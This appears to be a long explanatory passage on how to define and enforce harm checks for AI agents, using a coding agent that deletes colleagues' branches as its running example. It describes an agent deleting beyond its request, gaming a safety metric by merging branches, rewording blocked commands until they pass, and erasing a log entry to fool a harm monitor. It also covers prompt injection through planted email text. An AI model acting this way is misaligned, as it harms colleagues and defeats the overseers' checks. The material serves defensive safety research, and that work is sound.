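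Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, take another route. By their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than a default level of well-being.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation also allows some facts to be held fixed as they actually were. The scheduled job actually deleted nothing. If that is held fixed, the branch would have survived had the agent left it alone, so the agent's deletion caused the loss. Whether the loss counts as harm depends on the default. If the colleague could expect to keep her branch, the agent harmed her. If team policy already required the branch to be deleted, one could argue that the default was to have no branch, in which case the agent did no harm.

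Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default. They compare a diner who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, with one who does the same in a European country where nobody expects a tip. The causes and effects are identical, but they consider only the American waiter harmed. They regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people disagree about.

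Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds, but its human driver, Bob, officially needs 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into a fence, which injures Bob less badly than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but spared him something worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him because he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the manufacturer no longer has that excuse.

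Each team has found counterexamples to the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent that takes the default can never cause any. A doctor who follows the guidelines and triggers a rare allergic reaction would then have done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default in that case is no treatment, but choosing that default relies on an intuition about whether the doctor did harm.

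Their own counterexample involves a drowning soldier and two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. But the causation test allows us to assume that the first sharpshooter would not fire during a rescue, because in reality he didn't fire. Under that assumption the rescue succeeds, so by the definition of Beckers and colleagues the officer harmed the soldier. Richens and colleagues also describe a thief whose victim gets the same sum back from a kind colleague. The victim ends up at the default level, so the theft does not count as harm. Similarly, an agent's deletion of a branch would not count as harm if an administrator restored the branch from a backup.

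Later work still needs a baseline to be chosen in advance. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) compares an expert who uses a decision aid with the same expert working alone, so the aid can do harm only where the expert would have been right without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses a baseline decision that had a harmless outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an action with an alternative that does worse on average, and counts the people who would have had a better outcome under the alternative. These choices suit problems with a few fixed options, but a general-purpose agent would need a new baseline and a new causal model for almost every kind of action it proposes.

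### Measures that fail under pressure

A team that cannot define harm may instead measure something that usually accompanies it. For the branches, it could count the changes that a command would destroy and that exist nowhere else. A low count usually means that little is lost. But an agent that has to clear the branch list while keeping the count at zero could first merge every old branch into the main line. The deletions would then destroy no unique changes, but the main line would fill up with abandoned experiments.

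This is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Part of the effect is statistical. Suppose the measured danger of each possible action is its true danger plus an independent error, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent picks the action with the lowest measured danger out of 1,000, that action will on average appear about 4.6 points safer than the mean but actually be only about 2.3 points safer. The difference is error, and it grows as the agent searches more actions. If some errors are very large, they can account for nearly all of the apparent safety.

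A search can also change how the measure relates to harm, as the merging trick does. Nobody had merged dozens of dead branches just to lower a count before, so past data would not have shown the problem.

Richens and colleagues give an example from investing, where the variance of returns is a natural measure of danger. Alice has invested $80 and expects $100 back, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant could scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises expected return minus a penalty for variance never makes that trade, whatever the size of the penalty, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. Variance includes market swings that the assistant did not cause, so the assistant gives up Alice's expected profit to reduce them.

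They found a milder case in data on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. In their model, a dose somewhat lower than the one with the best average effect on symptoms reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by only 2%. The average effect was a reasonable guide to the right dose until the last small improvement, which greatly increased expected harm.

Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on the action, its context and its outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. For any such objective, there is some change in the environment after which maximising the objective leads to needless harm, even if engineers retrain the agent in the changed environment. The theorem assumes that the person cares enough about outcomes that the choice of action alone does not determine what they prefer. It does not show that such a change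 is likely.

An agent that proposes one command and accepts the verdict does little to test a safety check for errors. An agent that keeps rewording a blocked command until something passes is searching for those errors, even if it has no such aim. Training an agent to get its actions approved extends that search over millions of attempts.

### When people disagree

Someone has to decide what counts as harm before it can be measured. Developers usually ask a few people to label each example safe or unsafe and keep the majority answer. Lora Aroyo and colleagues at Google built the *DICES Dataset* (2023) to record the disagreement that this practice discards. It contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 raters in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters from the United States and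 India judged 990 conversations, with about 60 to 70 ratings for each. The dataset also records the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity, so researchers can see whether groups judge safety differently.

With so many ratings, a researcher can tell a unanimous verdict from a narrow one. Suppose 70 of the 123 raters call a conversation safe and 53 call it unsafe. The majority label is "safe", the same as if all 123 had agreed. If a developer had asked only three of these raters, chosen at random, the majority would have said "unsafe" about 40% of the time. When a safety check is tested against labels from so few people, the number of unsafe conversations it appears to miss can depend on which raters were chosen.

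Raters sometimes disagree because they are tired or have misread a reply, and adding more raters helps with that kind of error. When raters understand a conversation equally well but object to different things, adding more only measures the split more precisely. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues had a demographically varied group rate AI-generated images for 1,000 prompts. They found significant differences between groups in what people considered harmful, and these differences depended on the context.

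Both datasets concern words and pictures, and people may agree more readily that an agent should not wipe a server than that a joke is offensive. But people can also disagree about an action because their interests differ. In the branch deletion, the user who wants a short list and the colleague who wants her experiment back could agree on every fact about the command and still rate it differently.

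### The argument from information theory

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, expresses this as an inequality:

I(O; I) < H(O)

O is the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and the I inside the brackets is the specification. H(O) is the entropy of the true classification, which is the average number of bits needed to learn the right label. I(O; I) is the mutual information, which is how many of those bits the specification supplies on average. If half of all actions were harmful, H(O) would be 1 bit per action. A specification that supplied 0.6 bits would leave 0.4 bits of uncertainty.

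The entropy H(O) and the mutual information I(O; I) are defined only if O and I are random variables, so O must stand for the correct label of a randomly chosen action and I for the label the specification gives it. I(O; I) is then at most H(O), and the two are equal when the specification's label always determines the correct one. The disputed step in Young's argument is the claim that they can never be equal.

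The proof sketch assumes its conclusion in the first of its two steps, which is that true harm is external to the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks. The second step is that a perfect specification would lack nothing, which contradicts the first. But something can be external to a description and still match it completely. Whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar is a fact outside any particular computer program, and a short program gets it right every time. Harm may well be different, for the reasons that Waismann and the raters suggest, but then the argument depends on those reasons and the inequality adds little.

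*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), a later summary, derives the result from the same assumption that harm is external and the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. The inequality again gives only "at most", and the assumption is needed to get "less than". Young acknowledges in the first paper that its assumptions about formal systems and external reference could be challenged.

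Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how safe a system is, but it would be a poor guide for a safety check. A check that allowed every harmful action and blocked every harmless one would score a perfect 1, because reversing its answers would give the right labels. The ratio also ignores severity, so a rare catastrophe hardly affects it. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree about labels, but H(O) can be high even when everyone agrees, if harmful and harmless cases are equally common. And if people never come to agree, there may be no single O to measure.

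Young suggests that researchers study which kinds of harm leave the least ambiguity, since physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones. That would help a designer decide where an exact rule is worth writing.

### Forbidding more than necessary

Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification may not need a complete definition of harm. Designers can mark certain states as off limits in one particular setting and specify the task separately, without describing everything people value. Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach its goal while avoiding the forbidden states.

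A conservative rule, such as the one against changing any branch the agent did not create, does not refer to harm, current work or what a colleague could expect. It would also have prevented the deletion at two o'clock, whatever the scheduled job was about to do.

Such a rule only has to ensure that the actions it allows are harmless. It doesn't have to label every action correctly, so Young's inequality does not count against it. A check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, even though it carries no information about which actions are harmful. Because the rule is incomplete, it also blocks harmless actions, and the agent leaves many dead branches for someone else to delete.

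The designer still needs some knowledge of harm to draw the boundary. If a colleague started building on one of the agent's own branches an hour ago, the rule would permit a harmful deletion. Caution can also do damage, as when a leaked password stays online while the agent waits for approval. Ammann's reply works best where the forbidden states are easy to describe and refusing to act does little harm. She adds that several people can at least check a written specification for gaps before the agent runs.

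### Asking what an overseer would approve

For actions that no such rule covers, designers can rely on a judgment of the action itself instead of a definition of harm. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed this idea in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). He imagined an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly his human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A safety check can use a weaker standard and accept any action that an informed overseer would approve.

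This handles open texture better than a written rule. The overseer does not have to foresee the branch made by another agent, because the question comes up only when the agent proposes to delete it. The overseer can also consider a rule's purpose, and so approve removing a leaked password. No one has to choose a single baseline for all cases, because an overseer who hears about the scheduled job can decide how much it matters this time.

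The verdict then depends on what counts as "informed". An overseer who sees only the request to clean up old branches and the delete command might approve the command. The same person might refuse after reading the list of branches, and change their mind again after calling the colleague. The designer has to decide which facts the overseer gets and how long they may think. Some actions, such as running a long, intricate script, may be too complex for one person to evaluate. Christiano suggested that AI systems could help the overseer, but their advice would also need to be trustworthy.

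In practice, the check also has to predict approval, because nobody can consult a well-informed person about every command. Goodhart's law applies to this prediction as it does to any other measure. Christiano's agent picks the action with the highest predicted rating, which favours actions with overestimated ratings. Allowing or blocking a single proposal involves less of this selection, but an agent that learns which explanations win approval may get better at explaining its actions without making them any safer.

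Approval doesn't settle disagreements between people either. If the user would approve the deletion and the colleague would not, the designer has to decide whose approval counts.

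## Rules that can be enforced exactly

A short program can check some conditions on an action without predicting whether anyone would approve of it. For example, it can check whether a command deletes a branch, which server the command names and whether the user typed the branch's name. Operating systems and databases have enforced conditions like these for decades. Such conditions cover a useful part of what people mean by "safe", mainly who may do what to which object, in what order and with whose data.

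### A rule for deleting branches

One such rule for the coding agent, in plain pseudocode, is:

```
before delete_branch(server, branch):
    if server is remote and the user's request does not contain branch:
        block
    otherwise:
        allow
```

The check takes the server, the branch name and the text of the request as inputs, and searches the request for the branch name. If a command contains a pattern, the software works out which branches match and then applies the rule to each. As long as every deletion passes through this check, the agent cannot delete a remote branch whose name the user did not type. The rule would have stopped the bulk deletion in Anthropic's example, because "clean up old branches" contains no branch name.

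The rule also blocks harmless deletions. If a user asks the agent to delete the three branches she merged yesterday, the agent can look up their names, but the rule blocks the deletion because her request does not contain them.

The rule also allows harmful deletions. If the user writes "clean up the old branches but keep payment-fix", the rule lets the agent delete payment-fix because its name appears in the request.

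Changing the condition to "the user asked to delete this branch" would fix both cases in principle, but the program would then have to interpret the user's request. It is easier to change the interface so that the agent shows the user a list of matching branches, the user ticks the ones to delete, and the rule allows only those deletions. The user can still tick the wrong box, or tick a branch that a colleague needs.

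Enforcing a rule guarantees only that the agent follows it. People still have to judge whether the rule is adequate, and testing the enforcement code more thoroughly will not settle that.

### Permissions and allowlists

A permission system decides whether to allow an operation by looking up the account, the operation and the object in a table. For example, a Git server can give the agent an account that may read every branch but delete none. The server will then refuse every delete command the agent sends, however the language model behaves, provided that the agent cannot get access to another account.

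An allowlist blocks every action it doesn't name. It is safer than a blocklist, which permits anything its author failed to think of. But listing command names alone isn't enough. The Unix command `find` searches for files, but with the option `-delete` it deletes every file it finds. A useful allowlist therefore has to cover arguments as well as command names, and it has to be strict about commands that can start other programs.

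The guarantee does not cover harmful uses of a permitted operation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email. An attacker's planted instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, because the system permits email with any contents. To prevent this, the check must track where the data in the message came from and where it is allowed to go.

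### Following data from source to destination

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps track of this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python.
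2. A "quarantined" model, which has no access to tools, reads the email and extracts an address.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and attaches a record to each value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted.
4. Before the assistant sends the reminder, a policy checks the record. If the address is not one the user already trusts, the system can ask the user to approve it.

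Willison proposed the two separate models in 2023, without the records. Under that design, an attacker who wrote the email could not add a step to the plan but could trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address. The plan would then send the reminder, or a confidential document, to the attacker.

If the records and the policies are correct, text planted in an email cannot add a tool call to the plan or supply a value that a policy requires to be trusted. The guarantee does not cover false information in values that no policy restricts, or mistakes by the privileged model. If that model misread "keep payment-fix" and wrote a plan to delete the branch, its name would count as trusted because it came from the plan.

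CaMeL also blocks ordinary work. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran it on 97 AgentDojo tasks with no planted attacks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Both CaMeL and the researchers' extension of it blocked 17 tasks (17.5%), even though none contained an attack. In another 22, both systems allowed a plan that did not do what the user wanted. The researchers think a stronger planning model would reduce these failures. They did not run the same tasks without enforcement, so their results do not show how many more tasks would have been completed without CaMeL.

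### Rules about the order of steps

CaMeL checks each tool call as the agent makes it. If an agent's plan requires approval that nobody can give, the agent may do an hour of work before the check stops it. CaMeLoT examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a model checker, which is a program that searches every path through those states, tests rules such as

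AG(delete_branch → backup_made)

AG means "at every point on every path". The formula requires the agent to have already made a backup whenever it deletes a branch. If a path breaks the rule, the model checker returns that path, and the planning model can use it to repair the plan.

Rules of this kind can also require an action. In one example from the research, an agent that opens a security incident ticket must eventually resolve it or pass it to the response team. Checking individual calls cannot enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by not making a call.

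The method can reject a plan that would have been safe in practice, because its model checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times. The checker also can't use facts available only while the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The researchers could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL tool policies in advance and left the rest to CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* presents a more pessimistic view of analysing these plans, because Python lets a variable change type and lets errors redirect a program. CaMeLoT reduces the problem by relying on CaMeL's restricted Python, which excludes open-ended loops.

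Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, then altered a safe plan to break each rule in turn. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that the new rules work but not how often real plans would break them.

### Languages for writing policies

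*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing these rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one rule for a household robot, the trigger is that the robot is about to pour something. The check is whether the target is missing from a list of things that may get wet, such as a houseplant, and if so, the enforcement stops the robot. Enforcement can also mean asking the user, running a fixed action or telling the language model to reconsider. AgentSpec guarantees that the enforcement runs whenever the trigger occurs and the check is true.

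Without hand-written rules, a robot in a simulated home completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a hazard category. With the rules, it completed none in any of the ten categories, and the share of safe tasks it completed fell modestly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. But the researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test, so the result is weak evidence about hazards they had not considered.

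Their test of a coding agent shows that a rule can be enforced exactly and still flag harmless programs. Their counts add up to 333 flagged programs, of which the researchers judged 58 (17%) harmless on inspection. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding stored data in a way that can run hidden code. The rule had correctly detected the operation, but in the example the researchers describe, the data was fixed in the script and nothing dangerous could happen.

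The rules were worse when OpenAI's o1 language model wrote them. Given the instruction "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", it banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. Its rule against heating unsuitable objects missed a kettle filled with wine. Rules meant to protect system files sometimes covered only the files in the examples, which is the usual weakness of a blocklist. It is unclear how many dangerous household actions these rules missed, because the paper says they stopped 95.56% of risky cases but also reports a recall of 70.96%, and the two figures should be the same.

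*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents another policy language. Its rules allow or forbid a tool call depending on the arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule might allow `delete_branch` only when the server is local. Because different tasks need different tools, a language model writes a new policy from each user request, before it has read any outside data that an attacker could control.

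The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy permits nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. This guarantees that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval, but the first policy may still be wrong.

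On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a similar benchmark, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In both tests, however, they had the system approve every policy expansion automatically. This removes the protection of the approval step, so the results mostly measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies. With a policy written at the start and never changed, 2.5% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, none succeeded, and only 6% of the updates were expansions.

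Progent does not stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If a user asks an agent to buy a kettle, text planted by a seller may lead it to choose that seller's kettle, and the purchase would comply with the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend on policies being correct and complete, and that people make errors when writing them by hand.

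### Taking over while recovery is possible

A robot can obey every rule now and still be moving too fast to avoid a collision three seconds later. The simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and other engineers developed in the 1990s, is designed to prevent this by pairing a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple backup controller that engineers can verify. A switch lets the complex controller act only while the backup could still take over safely.

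Let R be the set of recoverable states, meaning those from which the backup can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely. Let F(s, a) be all the states that might follow if the system takes action a in state s. The switch applies this test:

allow a if F(s, a) ⊆ R; otherwise run the backup

A system that starts in R stays in R, because every allowed action leads to a state in R and the backup keeps the system there by definition. This holds for any complex controller, so the controller could be a language model.

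For example, a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. The complex controller proposes accelerating at the same rate for half a second. The robot would travel 1.125 metres while speeding up to 2.5 metres per second, then need another 3.125 metres to stop, for a total of 4.25 metres. If the wall is 4 metres away, the switch rejects the proposal and the robot brakes immediately, stopping after 2 metres.

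The guarantee covers only what the model of the robot includes. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs all 4 metres to stop from its present speed, and a slight delay causes a collision. Engineers can allow for wet floors by assuming weaker braking, but the backup will then interrupt more often when the floor is dry.

The idea of a recoverable state also applies to software agents, even though they rarely have momentum. The Git server could move each deleted branch to an archive that the agent cannot change and keep it for 30 days. A check would then allow a deletion only if the archive holds a copy. This would permit the deletion of yesterday's three merged branches, which the rule about names blocked, and someone could undo the mistaken deletion of payment-fix. A colleague might still lose an afternoon before noticing that her branch was gone. The approach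 also offers little for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a password or sending a message, because the only safe fallback is not to act.

### Estimating the chance of reaching a forbidden state

The simplex test needs a reliable model of everything that might follow an action, which nobody has for a language-model agent. Instead of checking the worst case, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Experts choose yes-or-no features, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts decide which states are unsafe. The software counts how often the agent moved from one state to another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

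A made-up example shows why it helps to look several steps ahead. Suppose that a coding agent looking through remote branches finishes safely at the next step with probability 0.19, deletes someone's work with probability 0.01, and otherwise keeps looking. The danger at each step is only 1%, but the chance that the run eventually ends in a deletion is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 5%

The probability of staying safe is therefore 0.95. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold chosen according to how much risk is acceptable. It would intervene here at a threshold of 0.97 but not at 0.9.

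Any method based on counting has trouble with rare events. ProbGuard's basic version adds one to the count of every transition that experts consider possible. If an agent left a state 100 times and never moved to the dangerous one of four possible next states, the estimated probability of that transition would be 1/104, or about 1%, instead of zero.

With enough recordings, the estimated probability of staying safe is likely to be close to the true one, and a formula gives the number needed. This assumes that the chosen features capture what matters and that the agent behaves in use as it did in the recordings. For the driving tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used only 30 runs per scenario, which they say is well below what the formal guarantee requires. ProbGuard still gave some warning before every violation. At the lowest threshold, one warning came 15.84 seconds ahead, but another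 came only 0.01 seconds ahead, too late to be useful.

In household tasks, adding a warning to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. The agent can ignore the warning, however. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but lowered task completion further.

### Where rules give way to interpretation

All these mechanisms need conditions that a program can evaluate. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied whether reusable instructions for ordinary tasks make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests, which required scoring thousands of actions. They used deterministic checks when a tool's arguments, its result or a change in the environment directly showed the violation, and a judge model when scoring depended on interpreting the request,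 the meaning of the action or the content it affected.

A check before execution can use the same division, but the result and the change in the environment do not exist yet, so the program has only the arguments, the current state and perhaps a prediction. For the branch deletion, it can verify that the server is remote, that the archive holds a copy and that the user ticked the branch. Deciding whether the user meant "old branches" to include a colleague's paused experiment requires interpretation.

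Designers can turn some questions that need judgment into ones a program can check exactly, as the tick boxes did and as a 90-day cutoff would for "old". The program then checks something slightly different from what the user meant, and someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

The same researchers tested a guard that relies entirely on a judge model to check actions before they run. On harmful household requests, it reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 71.3% to 38.7%, with no loss on harmless tasks. AgentSpec's hand-written rules had reduced the number of completed dangerous tasks from the same benchmark to zero. The comparison is unfair because Wang and colleagues knew which hazards to write rules for and counted only completed tasks, not every unsafe action. Still, when a hazard can be described physically, such as pouring water onto a laptop, writing a rule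 for it is probably worth the effort.

Zhang and colleagues also used requests involving fraud, harassment and disinformation, which often can't be defined by an exact rule. A rule can restrict an agent's emails to approved addresses, but those emails can still be fraudulent. On these requests, the judge model reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action from 22.8% to 6.9%, while completion of harmless tasks fell from 69.2% to 58.8%.

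## Bounding the probability of harm when the definition is uncertain

An exact rule has to use one definition of "harm". When the right definition is uncertain, a check can keep several and estimate how dangerous the action is under each. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which such estimates provide a reliable upper limit on the true probability of harm. Its proposed check blocks an action if a cautious but still plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm.

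Suppose several theories of the world are equally consistent with the data, and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm fails if the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate is safe, because the true probability cannot exceed it. But a large set of theories will probably include one under which every action is dangerous, so the check also has to take account of how well each theory fits the evidence.

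### Three theories about old branches

A theory here gives the probability of everything the check might observe, along with the probability that a given action causes harm. Theories can differ about the facts, about what "harm" means, or about both. Each theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes' rule updates it as data comes in:

new weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data under the theory

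The check then scales the weights so that they add up to 1. For the branch deletion, the result might look like this:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The branches are abandoned | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Someone may need one for an audit | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| A colleague has paused an experiment on one, and losing it would be harm | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 |

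Suppose the team blocks any action with a probability of harm above 0.05. The weighted average is the sum of the products, 0.042, so a check based on the average allows the deletion. A more cautious check finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's probability of harm. The paused-experiment theory has the largest product, and its probability of harm is 0.60, so this check blocks the deletion.

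If the weights are right, the average is the correct probability, and a team that accepts a 5% risk should accept this one. But the weights depend on limited data and on prior weights that someone had to choose, which is a reason for more caution.

The largest-product rule is not always stricter than the average. If new evidence lowered the probability of the paused-experiment theory to 0.01 and raised that of the first theory to 0.74, the first theory would have the largest product. The rule would then use that theory's harm estimate of 0.01, which is lower than the average of 0.018.

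### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues first assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also assume that the theories form a list, finite or infinite, that no two make identical predictions, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero. Then, after enough observations,

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ P(harm under the theory with the largest product)

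The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory almost surely ends up with the largest weight. Let w\* be its weight and h\* its probability of harm, and let w and h be the weight and probability of harm of the theory for which the product of the two is largest.

1. Because that theory has the largest product, w × h ≥ w\* × h\*.
2. Because the true theory has the largest weight, w\* × h ≥ w × h.
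3. Together these give w\* × h ≥ w\* × h\*, so h ≥ h\*.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and the number can't be inferred from the weights. In the branch example, the abandoned-branches theory may have the most weight because it is true or because there have been too few observations.

Independence is also unrealistic for an agent, because its next action depends on what it has seen and its actions change the server.

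### The bound for changing data

The second theorem allows the data to depend on earlier data and on the agent's actions. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its starting value. Misleading evidence can lower the weight for a while, but if the true theory starts with a weight of 1/3, for example, there is at most a 5% chance that its weight will ever fall below 1/60.

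The check therefore keeps every theory with a reasonable weight and uses the highest probability of harm among them. To decide which to keep, it ranks the theories by weight and applies a parameter α between 0 and 1. A theory stays if

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weights of all theories ranked above it)

The paused-experiment theory is ranked last, so the sum in brackets is 1. At α = 0.05, the theory needs a weight of at least 0.05. Its weight is exactly 0.05, so the check keeps it and blocks the deletion because of its harm estimate of 0.60. At α = 0.10, the theory would need a weight of 0.10, so the check drops it. The check keeps the audit theory because its weight of 0.25 is above 0.10 × 0.95. The highest remaining harm estimate is 0.02, so the check allows the deletion.

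By the theorem, if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the set is never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time. The risks of the allowed actions still add up as the agent takes more of them, but confidence in this bound doesn't fall, unlike confidence in a world model that might be wrong at every step.

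High confidence requires a very small α. If the three theories started with equal weights, α = 0.05 would give just under 85% confidence, and α = 0.10 would give just under 70%. For 95% confidence, α would have to be below 1/60. With a million equally likely theories, it would have to be below 1 in 20 million, so a theory with almost no support could block an action. The designer also has to assume a minimum prior weight for the true theory, because nobody knows which theory is true.

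### When the true theory is not on the list

Both bounds fail if the true theory is not among those considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. As the tosses continue, the weight on each false theory repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 1.

A missing theory may produce no such warning. If a nightly job reads one of the old branches and none of the three theories includes that job, the deletion could count as harmless under all three. Adding theories makes such a gap less likely, but it leaves less prior weight for each one.

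The true theory has to be right about harm as well as about Git. Data can favour one reading of "harm" over another only if the two predict different observations. Server logs may show whether the colleague returned to her branch, but not whether losing a draft she no longer wanted would count as harm. Two theories that differ only on that question keep the same ratio of weights however many logs the check uses. The method therefore needs a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work, even though developers don't have to write down a definition of harm.

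The second bound can still be useful here because it allows theories with identical predictions. If α is small enough, both readings stay in the set and the stricter one determines the bound.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten visible yes-or-no features. An option's average reward was the number of features it had from a hidden list, and random noise raised or lowered each reward. If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so seeking higher rewards also made an explosion more likely.

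An episode lasted at most 25 steps, and the researchers averaged results over 10,000 episodes. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists was a theory, and all the theories started with the same weight. The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which blocked options whose estimated probability of an explosion was above a limit. If a guardrail blocked all ten options, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Estimate compared with the limit | Result |
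|---|---|---|
| True theory | The real probability, which a practical check would not know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 0.1 |
| Weighted average | The average over all theories | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| Largest product | The estimate of the theory with the largest product | Few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | The highest estimate in a large set | Almost every action blocked, so few deaths and little reward |
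| Plausible set, α near 1 | The highest estimate in a very small set | Few actions blocked and frequent deaths, with more reward up to a point |

The deaths under the true theory show how quickly a small risk per action accumulates. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, about 93% of 25-step episodes would end in one. At that limit, a very high α could reduce the total reward, because the agent often died before it could collect much.

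Intermediate values of α did about as well as the weighted average. Some led to fewer deaths and more reward, while others did worse on both. This is disappointing for the more complicated method, because the test suited it well. The true theory was always on the list, and the list was short enough for a computer to go through in full.

A separate test, in which the agent chose at random and nothing exploded, measured how often the plausible-set estimate was at least as high as the true probability. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. The guarantee is weak here because each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, and any α above that gives no guarantee. But for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall rate was good because of less dangerous actions, so a designer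 who looked only at that rate would have missed the underestimates.

### Harm and recorded harm

Suppose the check learns about harm from an incident log. One theory predicts when deletions cause harm, and another predicts when the log will show that they did. As long as the log is accurate, both theories predict the same entries, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

Suppose the agent deletes a colleague's branch and erases the log entry for the deletion. The harm theory might have given a 1% chance of finding no entry after such a deletion, and the recorded-harm theory 99%. If the two theories started with equal weights, their weights are now 0.01 and 0.99. At α = 0.05, the check drops the correct theory and keeps one under which erasing the evidence makes an action harmless.

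Bengio and colleagues propose preventing the first failure. As α approaches zero, both theories become almost certain to stay in the set for as long as the log has been accurate. If the harm theory also counts tampering with the log as harm, the check can block the first attempt. This doesn't help if the log has already failed for an ordinary reason, such as a colleague never reporting her loss.

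### Making the bound usable

Even with accurate records, a simple theory may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues do not know how to limit the resulting false alarms. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour for the agent, which would provide evidence against such theories.

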